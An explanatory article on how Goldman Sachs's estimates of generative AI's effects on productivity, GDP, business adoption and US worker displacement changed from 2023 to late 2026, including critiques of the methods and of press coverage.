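# Goldman Sachs's revisions of its generative AI job and growth estimates since 2023

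## What did Goldman Sachs estimate in 2023?

Economists at Goldman Sachs, a US investment bank, have published estimates of the economic effects of generative AI since March 2023. Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text, images, code and other content in response to requests in ordinary language. The estimates mainly cover how much of people's work the technology could take over and how much faster economies could grow as a result. The bank has revisited them several times, and by December 2026 it had raised its estimate of the share of US workers AI will displace from 6–7% to about 9%.

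Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs Research wrote the 2023 estimates under Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist. Fortune (2025) credits Hatzius with leading the team behind the AI Adoption Tracker, a recurring report on AI use, investment and labor market effects. Its headline adoption rate comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which asks businesses whether they use AI. By July 2025 Briggs headed the global economics team, and Sarah Dong had joined as a co-author.

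Goldman Sachs gives most of its full reports only to clients. Everyone else gets summaries on the bank's website, podcast transcripts, press accounts and the occasional redacted edition. But a complete copy of the March 2023 report circulates online, so outsiders can check its method in detail.

### From tasks to jobs

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* on 26 March 2023. They started with O*NET, a US database of what workers do in more than 900 occupations. O*NET sorts work into 39 activities and rates the difficulty of each on a seven-point scale. After reviewing the literature on likely uses of generative AI, the economists picked 13 activities the technology could automate, including getting information, scheduling work and performing administrative tasks.

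They then assumed that AI could handle those activities up to difficulty level 4. In data analysis, a level 4 task is something like calculating the interest cost of financing a new building. Analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is a level 6 task, which is too difficult for AI in the base case. They also ruled out automation in occupations where people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor.

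Goldman Sachs's economists weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity to estimate the share of its workload that AI could in principle automate. This share, called AI exposure, describes what AI might be able to do and is not a forecast of job loss. About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure, and in most of those it covered between a quarter and half of the workload. After also weighting occupations by employment, the economists concluded that AI could automate a quarter of current US work tasks. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, compared with 6% in construction and 4% in maintenance and repair.

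The 25% depends on a judgment about AI's capability, since the economists didn't measure AI doing anyone's job. Under other assumptions about task difficulty and physical work, they got between 15% and 35%. The outside estimates they collected ranged from 23% to 47%, in part because some of those researchers also counted robotics.

To get from tasks to jobs, Hatzius and colleagues treated a job as likely to be replaced if at least half of its weighted tasks were open to automation, as likely to be assisted if the share was 10–49%, and as unaffected below that. With those cutoffs, AI would replace 7% of US employment, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They offered the cutoffs "for illustration", but used the 7% in their growth calculation. It assumes that AI fully displaces about 7% of workers, meaning that these people lose their present jobs to automation, whether or not they later find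 others.

In *AI Exchanges* (2025), a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded that July, Briggs said the bank's forecasts had "always assumed a 6-7% displacement rate". The March 2023 report supports his claim, with a rate at the top of that range.

The same calculation assumes that most displaced workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. This means some frictional unemployment, which lasts while people look for new work, but little structural unemployment, which persists because the economy needs less human labor or different skills. As historical support, Hatzius and colleagues cited research by the economist David Autor and co-authors, who found that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. However, they also cited work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created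 new roles for them. On that evidence, they acknowledged that AI's direct effect on demand for labor could be negative at first.

### The 300 million jobs

The report's most quoted estimate was that 18% of work worldwide, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs, was exposed to automation. The economists extended their US and European results to the rest of the world, adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies.

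Goldman Sachs's estimate was in full-time equivalents, which add up parts of jobs, but the word "equivalent" got lost. Four full-time jobs with a quarter of their tasks exposed to automation count as one full-time equivalent, and all four people may stay employed. In the US, a quarter of the work was exposed, but only 7% of employment fell into the group likely to be replaced, and the economists expected most of those workers to find other jobs. They gave no worldwide count of jobs lost.

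Headlines nonetheless described exposed jobs as jobs that AI could replace, as in Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts*. The article itself quoted the economists' view that AI would complement jobs more often than replace them. Goldman Sachs's public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, also said that not all automated work would lead to layoffs.

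### How 1.5 points a year becomes 15%

Hatzius and colleagues added up three effects on labor productivity, or output per hour worked: savings from the labor that AI displaces, higher output from workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers once they find new ones. For workers who keep their jobs, they drew on five academic studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where the median gain in annual productivity growth was 2.6 percentage points (for example, from 1% to 3.6%).

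Goldman Sachs's estimates for the US added up to just under 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year from generative AI, for ten years. Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* compared this with average growth of 1.3% in the decade through 2022, which meant that growth would roughly double.

Goldman Sachs acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain. The boost ranged from 0.3 percentage points a year if AI could manage only simple tasks to 2.9 if it could manage very hard ones. Even with no displacement, the boost was 1.2 points, because most of the gain came from people who kept their jobs and got more done.

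Ten years at 1.5 percentage points a year adds up to 15%, or 16% with compounding. But the estimate was "just under" 1.5 points, and at 1.4 points the compounded gain is 14.9%. The total of about 15% is the productivity uplift, meaning the rise in the level of labor productivity once firms have fully adopted AI. In August 2025, Goldman Sachs still put the uplift at around 15% for the US and other developed markets.

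In this calculation, the 15% uplift speeds up growth only until the higher level is reached. Slower adoption would delay the gain without reducing it. If the change took 30 years, the uplift would add about half a percentage point a year.

### Why global GDP rose by 7% in one estimate and 15% in another

In March the economists also estimated that AI could eventually raise global GDP, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. This too is a change in level, meaning that after a decade of widespread adoption, each year's output would be 7% higher than otherwise. Later in 2023 the bank gave a figure of "as much as 15%", but most of the increase did not come from a change in the forecast.

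Kamel (2023), in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade*, quoted Goldman Sachs in July as putting the direct gain at 7%. The effect could be closer to 13% if AI permanently displaced very few workers and the capital stock (the machines, buildings, computers and software that people work with) grew in step with labor productivity. If workers become able to do 15% more but their employers add no equipment, output rises by less than 15%.

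In an article in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), Briggs worked through the US case, where labor accounts for 62% of output. Multiplying the 15% uplift by that share gives a 9.2% gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined (the rounded inputs give 9.3%). Investment that expands the capital stock to match brings the GDP gain to 15%.

By October the bank's global estimate was 10–15%. Cabral (2023), in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*, presented this as an increase from an earlier 7–13%. But the October range assumed that workers would not be permanently displaced and that capital would keep pace, so it should be compared with the earlier 13%, which falls inside the new range.

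### The first change to the bank's growth forecasts

All the figures so far describe what AI could do after widespread adoption. In March 2023, Hatzius and colleagues kept them out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts because the uncertainty was too great. But in late October, the economists added an AI effect to their long-term growth forecasts.

Anstey reported for Bloomberg that Goldman expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, bringing its growth forecasts for those years to 2% and 2.3%. Without AI, growth would be 1.9% in both years, so AI accounted for all of the projected acceleration. In the euro area, AI would add 0.1 points from 2028 and 0.3 by 2034. The boost would reach 0.3 points in Japan by 2033 and 0.2 in China by 2034. Cabral reported that the boost in less advanced emerging markets would not exceed 0.1 points until 2034 or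 later.

In its public summary of the October work, Goldman Sachs gave two main reasons why the addition was 0.4 points, far below 1.5. One is double counting. The bank's forecasts already assumed continuing technological progress, and investment in information and communication technology had been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years. Some of AI's contribution would therefore replace growth already in the forecasts.

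The other is that underlying productivity growth has been slowing. Briggs and Kodnani cited research suggesting that productivity tends to rise by similar absolute amounts each year, not by a constant percentage. An economy that adds one unit a year grows by 1% from a base of 100 but 0.5% from a base of 200. On this view, AI would partly offset a slowdown that was coming anyway. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023), a set of slides from that November, followed the same progression, from "Significant Upside to Global GDP" down to "Moderate Upside to Potential Growth".

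Slow adoption also lowered the estimate. Briggs said in 2024 that the 0.4-point figure corresponds to a 6.1% gain in US GDP from AI by 2034 before offsets, well short of the full 15%. The net gain is smaller, at about 2% if the yearly boost rises in a straight line from 0.1 points in 2027 to 0.4 points in 2034.

Some economists thought even 6.1% was far too high. In an interview that Nathan and Grimberg published alongside Briggs's article, Acemoglu largely agreed with Briggs about what AI could do, starting from a similar level of exposure, about 20% of tasks. But he estimated that only 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks and a GDP gain of 0.9%. Briggs accepted that automating many exposed tasks was not yet cost-effective and might not be within a decade, but expected costs to fall as they have for other technologies. Briggs also counted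 gains from new tasks and from workers moving to new jobs, which Acemoglu left out.

### Where the 2027 date came from

Hatzius and colleagues based the delayed start on two precedents, the electric motor and the personal computer. They found that both led to productivity booms worth about 1.5 percentage points a year, but only some 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. Two cases are thin evidence for a rule, but they show that a useful invention can take a long time to affect national statistics.

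AI was still far from meeting that standard. Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025*, from the summer of 2023, cited a 2021 survey in which only 4% of US firms reported using AI in their business processes. Fewer than a quarter of chief executives expected generative AI to affect their company or reduce its need for labor within one to three years, though a large majority expected to adopt it within three to ten years.

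The March report gave no calendar date for the productivity boom. Its ten-year period begins once about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. The report's only dated projection was that US investment in AI could approach 1% of GDP by 2030. The summer article projected a meaningful effect on the US economy starting sometime between 2025 and 2030, and the October forecasts narrowed that to 2027. Briggs repeated this 2023 forecast unchanged in 2024, in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*.

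| Figure published in 2023 | Value | Month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work tasks that AI could automate | 25% (range 15–35%) | March | Model estimate |
| Full-time-equivalent jobs exposed worldwide | 300 million | March | Model estimate |
| US workers displaced | About 7% | March | Assumption in the model |
| Extra US labor productivity growth | Just under 1.5 points a year for ten years | March | Model estimate |
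| Gain in the level of global GDP | 7% | March | Model estimate |
| The same, if capital keeps pace and workers find new jobs | 10–15% | October | Model estimate |
| Addition to US GDP growth | 0.1 points in 2027, 0.4 in 2034 | October | Forecast |
| Addition to euro area GDP growth | 0.1 points in 2028, 0.3 in 2034 | October | Forecast |

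## When does Goldman Sachs expect AI to raise growth, and how does it track adoption?

In 2024 and early 2025, Goldman Sachs repeated its forecast that AI would start to raise US growth in 2027. Its public statements in 2026 are less specific about timing.

### What happened to the 2027 date

In a 2024 interview on the Goldman Sachs website, Briggs said that the first year of data had not changed the forecast, because it assumed no boost from AI before 2027. He said adoption had risen only slightly, as the team expected, and AI would probably not be a main driver of growth for another three years. The year's data was not much of a test, because only an early effect from AI could have contradicted the forecast.

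Goldman Sachs had a better reason to revise its forecast in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly developed sophisticated models at a lower cost than existing ones. Briggs wrote that adoption "could happen sooner" as a result, especially outside the US. But he expected little effect in the near term, because companies cited a lack of knowledge about AI and worries about privacy more often than cost as barriers to adoption. Goldman Sachs still forecast that AI would start to raise US growth in 2027 and that the effect would peak in the early 2030s, with other large economies a few years behind.

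That March, Briggs and Dong repeated the 2027 start and wrote that the uplift would continue through the late 2030s, as Confino reported in *Here's when AI will launch a decade-long cycle of economic growth* (2025). The early-2030s peak doesn't quite match the 2023 path, in which the boost was largest in 2034. But the bank described its view as unchanged, so the difference looks more like loose wording than a revision.

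Goldman Sachs has also projected US potential growth, the pace the economy can sustain. It expects productivity to grow by about 1.7% a year through 2029 and slightly faster, about 1.9%, in the early 2030s. The bank lists faster AI adoption as one reason growth could turn out higher.

*Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng of how long computers took to raise productivity. Investment in information and communication technology modestly reduced productivity for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. One cause of the delay was the need to reorganize work. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and new ways of working. Peng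 found that AI hardware investment is rising faster than computer investment did at the same stage, but that spending on reorganization appears to be rising more slowly.

Goldman's official view was still that AI would "meaningfully boost productivity growth over the next decade". Lichtenberg, a journalist, extrapolated from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that the payoff would come in 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034. This is not a new Goldman forecast, though it makes 2027 look early. In September, *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), the bank's summary of a discussion with Hatzius, described a "multi-decade structural shift". Neither Goldman statement gives a starting year, so neither confirms nor replaces 2027.

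### Buying AI equipment and benefiting from it

The 2027 forecast covers productivity gains from firms' use of AI. Much of the news about AI and growth concerns spending on chips, servers and data centers. That spending can raise GDP immediately, even before anyone puts the equipment to productive use.

How much AI investment raises US GDP depends on where the equipment comes from. Suppose a US company spends $100 million on servers, and $80 million of that goes to manufacturers in Taiwan. Statisticians add $100 million to US investment and subtract $80 million for imports, so US GDP rises by $20 million. The other $80 million counts toward Taiwan's GDP. Spending the same amount the next year would add nothing to growth, because growth depends on the increase in spending.

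Hatzius used this reasoning to argue that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* compared his remark with much higher estimates. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, had calculated that investment in software and information processing equipment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. Furman's category includes much equipment and software unrelated to AI, but Hatzius said imports were the main reason such estimates were exaggerated.

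Official statistics may also miss some of what the US produces. In a September 2025 note, Peng, Briggs and Dong estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The official figures included only $45 billion of that, about 0.1 points a year, according to *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025). This is mainly because the statistics treat semiconductors as inputs to other products. A chip in a laptop enters GDP when someone buys the laptop, but a chip that a company installs in its own data center may not be counted at all.

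The economists estimated the $160 billion by taking company revenues and subtracting price increases, sales of equipment made abroad and imported inputs. The figure is compatible with Hatzius's "basically zero", since the measured contribution in the same note was tiny.

Goldman's later forecasts of how much AI spending will add to GDP growth are similar when semiconductors are treated the same way. In March 2026, the bank expected AI spending to add 0.1–0.2 points to that year's growth. In November, it forecast 0.6 points for 2027, but only 0.2 without semiconductors, as Reuters reported in *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The 0.2 figure is the one comparable with the March forecast.

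The forecast for AI spending, on the other hand, has risen a lot. In 2023, Hatzius and colleagues thought US investment in AI could approach 1% of GDP by 2030. By early 2025 the bank had forecast a peak of 2%. In November 2026 it expected spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4% of GDP. The three forecasts may not cover exactly the same spending, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

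Goldman expects the biggest year-on-year change in AI investment relative to GDP in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). If the 2027 productivity forecast still holds, investment and productivity gains will both affect GDP that year, so strong growth won't by itself be evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

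In March 2026, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. Companies that measured AI's effect on particular tasks reported a median gain of about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. But Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (2026) that only 10% of S&P 500 management teams had quantified AI's effect on any specific use, and 1% its effect on earnings. Companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so the 30% probably overstates the typical gain.

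*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These results fit a forecast in which the effect starts in 2027, but also one in which it starts later.

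### What the tracker measures

In the 2024 interview, Briggs said Goldman watches adoption closely because AI can't save time until people use it. He did not expect a large effect on productivity until companies were applying it "in the regular work production process". Investment and executives' plans are weaker evidence of that kind of use, because a company can buy software or run a trial without changing how it works.

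The AI Adoption Tracker's headline rate comes from one question in the BTOS. Each year the Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels of roughly 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks. The sample excludes businesses without employees, as well as farms, railroads, religious organizations and government, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

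Participation is voluntary, and most businesses don't answer. A National Academies document put the response rate for a set of additional AI questions at around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses. The Census Bureau adjusts the results for differences in response by state, industry and size. This adjustment can't correct for AI users being more or less willing to respond than similar firms that don't use AI.

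Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) traced how the wording has changed since.

The question covers all AI, including machine learning and voice recognition. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) has a separate question about generative AI. Briggs was therefore wrong to say in 2024 that about 5% of companies used "generative AI" in regular production. A factory that inspected parts with an older machine vision system would have counted toward the 5%, while a law firm that used ChatGPT only to draft emails was not supposed to count. As a measure of generative AI use, the figure could be too high or too low.

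### The jump in late 2025

Adoption rose slowly at first, from 5.9% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.1% in the fourth, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs*. *How much is AI really replacing jobs?* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gave the next two readings as 7.4% and 9.2%. The rate reached 9.7% by the third quarter of 2025, and Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs also comes to cool down AI* (2025) described adoption as slowing.

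Three months later the same outlet published *The surge in AI adoption among American companies?* (2025), because the adoption rate had reached 17.4%. But the Census Bureau had broadened its question on 17 November 2025 to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", which added marketing, accounting, human resources and other office work.

The tracker's rate rose by 7.7 points, having never before risen by more than 1.8 in a quarter. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compared the old and new series for five large industries. The increase ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. Many manufacturers were probably already using AI in the office but not on the production line, since their use is unlikely to have more than doubled in a few weeks.

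One series cannot be reliably converted into the other because the two questions were never asked during the same period. A government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, and the new wording began when it resumed. The safest approach is to compare readings only within each series.

| Tracker reading | Businesses using AI | Kind of use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 5.9% | Producing goods or services | PYMNTS |
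| Fourth quarter 2024 | 6.1% | Producing goods or services | PYMNTS |
| First quarter 2025 | 7.4% | Producing goods or services | Lichtenberg |
| Second quarter 2025 | 9.2% | Producing goods or services | Lichtenberg |
| Third quarter 2025 | 9.7% | Producing goods or services | Wallstreetcn |
| December 2025 | 17.4% | Any business function | Wallstreetcn |
| March 2026 | Just under 19% | Any business function | Fortune |
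| December 2026 | 25.0% | Any business function | Fortune |

The March 2026 figure comes from *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the December figure comes from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Adoption rose by 3.8 percentage points in the last year of the old series and by 7.6 points in the first year of the new one. But relative to its starting level, adoption grew more slowly in the new series, by 44% compared with 64% in the old one.

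The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", notes that this was formerly AI, and gives new examples such as generative tools for marketing and coding. Goldman's December reading was only 0.4 points higher than its previous one, so there is no sign of a second jump.

### Which businesses use AI

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six consecutive surveys through early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20–49. The rate for businesses with one to four employees was 23.3%, slightly higher than for those with five to 19.

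The gap was much narrower under the old question. In September 2025, about 12% of the largest firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, down from around 14% that July. Commentators took the dip as a sign that big companies were losing interest. But use among these firms later rose, from about 30% in early 2026 to about 40% by October, as measured by the new question.

AI use varies by industry at least as much as by firm size. In early May 2026, 19.8% of U.S. businesses used AI, but the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and only about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In Goldman's December 2026 tracker, adoption was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

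### Why other surveys give higher numbers

At the end of 2025, the BTOS rate was about 18%. Allen compared this with two other US surveys from November 2025. In one, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the other, a survey of business executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce.

Most of the difference comes from what each survey counts. The BTOS counts a bakery with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000. If nine firms have five workers each, another has 455, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. US employment is similarly concentrated. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment.

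The 78% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, not the share who use it themselves. The 41% includes a lot of light use, since just 12% of workers had used generative AI daily in the previous week. Allen suggested that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. Some BTOS respondents don't know what their company uses, although about 10% choose "do not know" when that happens.

Goldman polled about 100 of its own investment bankers on how their clients use AI. They put adoption at 37%, when the Census Bureau's rate was about 10%, as Axios reported in *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025). Investment banks mostly serve large companies, but size alone can't explain the gap, because the Census rate for large firms was then only about 12%. A broader definition of use probably explains more, since the Census figure for large firms rose to a similar level once the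 bureau asked about use in any business function. The bankers were also reporting secondhand.

Other measures are higher still. Benaich (2026) noted in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9% of US businesses in the payments data of Ramp, a financial software company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but more than a third of respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. The BTOS is the best of these sources for the share of all US businesses that use AI, but it is a poor guide to the share of work that involves AI.

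### How well firms predict their own use

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Businesses were too optimistic at first. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper covered by TechInformed.

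Firms' predictions of their own AI use then became more accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. By December 2026, firms were underestimating their use, which was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier.

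In Goldman's December tracker, the share of businesses expecting to use AI was 28.2%, about three points above current use. The Census Bureau also asks current users whether they expect to use AI, so the figure includes them. Lichtenberg mistakenly described it as "another" 28.2% of businesses, which would mean that more than half will soon be using AI.

The adoption rate matters for the growth forecast because in Goldman's two historical precedents, the productivity boom came when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. If AI adoption keeps rising by 7.6 points a year, it will reach half in early 2030. But a business counts as an adopter if it used AI for a single office task in the previous two weeks, a much lower bar than refitting a factory with electric motors.

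## How many US workers does Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace?

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over roughly ten years. Until June 2026 its estimate was 6–7%. Goldman expects the economy to create enough new jobs for displaced workers, so neither figure is a forecast of net job losses.

### The August 2025 study

By the summer of 2025, news of AI-related layoffs had raised fears of widespread job losses, and people were telling Briggs that his estimated displacement rate was too low. He and Dong reviewed more than 800 occupations to judge whether AI would replace workers or only make them more productive. According to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), they considered how repetitive the work is, how serious an AI's errors would be, how a job's tasks are connected, and how valuable the tasks exposed to AI are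 compared with prevailing wages. If AI can take over only the less valuable part of a job, the employer still needs someone to do the rest.

On these criteria, the occupations at highest risk included computer programmers, accountants, legal and administrative assistants, customer service representatives and proofreaders. Air traffic controllers, chief executives, radiologists and members of the clergy were among the safest.

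Goldman Sachs estimates in its baseline case that AI will displace 6–7% of US workers once companies have fully adopted it. Under other assumptions, which its public summary doesn't identify, the estimate ranges from 3% to 14%, so the baseline figure is much less precise than it looks.

Briggs and Dong also estimated that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if existing uses of AI spread across the economy and nobody found new ones. The estimate assumes that employers cut staff in proportion to the efficiency gain, so a call center needing 10% less labor per call would employ 10% fewer people. A company that used its savings to lower prices and win customers might cut fewer. The 2.5% also depends on how companies used AI in mid-2025, so it is out of date.

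Briggs told the Goldman Sachs podcast that he had spent a couple of weeks checking the bank's old assumption and that the result was "broadly in the ballpark", so the 6–7% was not a new forecast. His review of risk factors gave about the same answer as the 2023 method, which is mildly reassuring, but the same team did both and knew which number it was checking.

### What displacement does to unemployment

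Most displaced workers find other jobs, so displacing 6–7% of workers would raise the unemployment rate by much less than 6–7 percentage points. Briggs and Dong based their estimate of the increase on a historical pattern, in which each extra percentage point of productivity growth from technology has typically raised US unemployment by 0.3 points and the effect has disappeared after two years. Spread over ten years, the 15% productivity gain is about 1.5 points a year, which would raise unemployment by 0.45 points, in line with Goldman's estimate of half a point.

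The two-year limit applies to each year's productivity gain, not to the whole transition. AI would displace additional workers each year for a decade, so unemployment would stay about half a percentage point above trend until the transition was nearly over.

Faster adoption would make the increase much larger. Briggs said that if all the displacement happened within one to three years, it would add 2–2.5 points to the unemployment rate, which he called "a pretty big macroeconomic shock". Under the 0.3 rule, unemployment would rise by a similar 2.25 points if the 15% uplift arrived over two years.

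In January 2026, Briggs and Dong kept their 6–7% displacement estimate and put the peak rise in unemployment at around 0.6 percentage points, or one million people, as Edwards (2026) reported in *'Humans could go the way of horses'*. The newsletter article *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse* gave their other scenarios. Unemployment would rise by about 1.2 points if companies adopted AI faster or if AI displaced more labor than past technologies did, and by about 2.4 points, or four million people, if both happened. In March, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) repeated the 6–7% and 0.6-point estimates.

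### Why 6–7% became 9%

Briggs raised the displacement estimate in June 2026 because he had changed how he counted. He now counts the flow of workers out of their jobs instead of the stock of unemployed workers, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Suppose 100 people lose their jobs to automation in January. By June, 60 have found new jobs and ten have stopped looking. Only the remaining 30 count as unemployed, although automation displaced all 100.

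Goldman found that each 1% productivity gain from technology raises the job destruction rate by 0.5–0.6 percentage points over the following two years. It still expected AI to raise productivity by 15%, and multiplying the two figures gives displacement of 7.5–9%. This is a reconstruction, not Goldman's published working, but it suggests Briggs used the top of the range. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) explained the 15 million using a rate of "about half a percentage point", which would give only 12.5 million.

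So the increase to 9% doesn't mean Goldman now thinks AI is more capable or that companies will adopt it faster. The new figure is also well inside the 3–14% range from 2025.

The calculation is partly circular. To estimate the 15% uplift in 2023, the economists assumed that AI would displace about 7% of workers, and they now use that uplift to estimate displacement. In Briggs's 2024 version of the model, a scenario with more displacement raised the yearly productivity boost from 1.5 points to 2.4. If the 9% displacement estimate is right, the uplift should probably be somewhat above 15%. The inconsistency is likely small, because most of the uplift comes from people who keep their jobs.

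PYMNTS's headline wrongly described the 15 million jobs as eliminated, as many outlets did with the 300 million in 2023. On the bank's podcast that June, Briggs said the 15 million were workers who would be "reallocated to new positions".

| Published | Workers displaced | Peak rise in unemployment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7% | 2–2.5 points | All displacement within one to three years |
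| August 2025 | 2.5% at risk | Not given | Existing uses spread, and staff cuts match efficiency gains |
| August 2025 | 6–7% | About 0.5 points | Full adoption, with gradual displacement |
| January 2026 | 6–7% | About 0.6 points | Adoption over about ten years |
| January 2026 | Not given | About 2.4 points | Faster adoption and more displacement than with past technologies |
| June 2026 | About 9% | Under 1 point | Losses spread over ten years, and most people find work within a year |

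### Layoffs that wait for a recession

The forecast of less than one point depends on job losses being spread fairly evenly over the decade, but Briggs's own research suggests that they won't be. In October 2026 he examined the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. The share was stable while the economy grew, but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

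One explanation is that companies use recessions to restructure. Briggs raised this concern in 2025, and two of Goldman's US economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, made the same argument that October. Four recessions is a small sample, and recessions destroy jobs for reasons unrelated to automation, but an ordinary slump in demand wouldn't explain why the routine jobs never came back.

Briggs also found that a 1% productivity gain from technology added 0.1–0.2 percentage points more to unemployment when the overall jobless rate was rising. At 1.5 points of productivity growth a year, that is an extra 0.15–0.3 points, or more if companies bring automation forward.

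The October research included 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit especially hard, among them bank tellers, travel agents and typists. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% over five years, and by nearly 60% for photo processors, according to the Chinese-language article *25% of Jobs Gone in Five Years* (Zhao, 2026). It fell another 4% for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate. Since Goldman chose the worst-affected occupations, these losses are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for the typical exposed job.

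Briggs concluded that AI could displace "up to" 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. The 3% is consistent with Zhao's finding that hiring falls by about 0.2 points for each 1% productivity gain, which implies a 3-point fall for a 15% gain. The 9% comes from data on all job separations, which include quits as well as dismissals. Adding the two percentages would not give the fall in employment, because many of the displaced workers would soon be working elsewhere.

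Goldman's outlook for 2027, published in November, does not include a recession. The bank expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Is the 15% uplift too high?

Goldman calculates displacement from the productivity uplift, so halving the uplift would halve the displacement. Acemoglu thinks the uplift will be far less than half of Goldman's figure, at least within ten years. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.53% over the decade, compared with Goldman's 9.2%.

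In the report edited by Nathan and Grimberg, Briggs calculated how much each of his disagreements with Acemoglu contributed to the gap between their estimates. Slightly more than half of the gap came from the share of tasks that AI automates, which Briggs put at 25% and Acemoglu at 4.6%. More than a quarter came from new tasks and workers' moves to new occupations.

Most of the rest came from different assumptions about costs and about how much more the remaining workers would produce. Acemoglu assumed labor cost savings of 27%, the average of two studies. He left out a third study, which found savings of 56%, because it tested programmers on a simple task for which the AI had extensive training. Including it would have raised the average to 36%.

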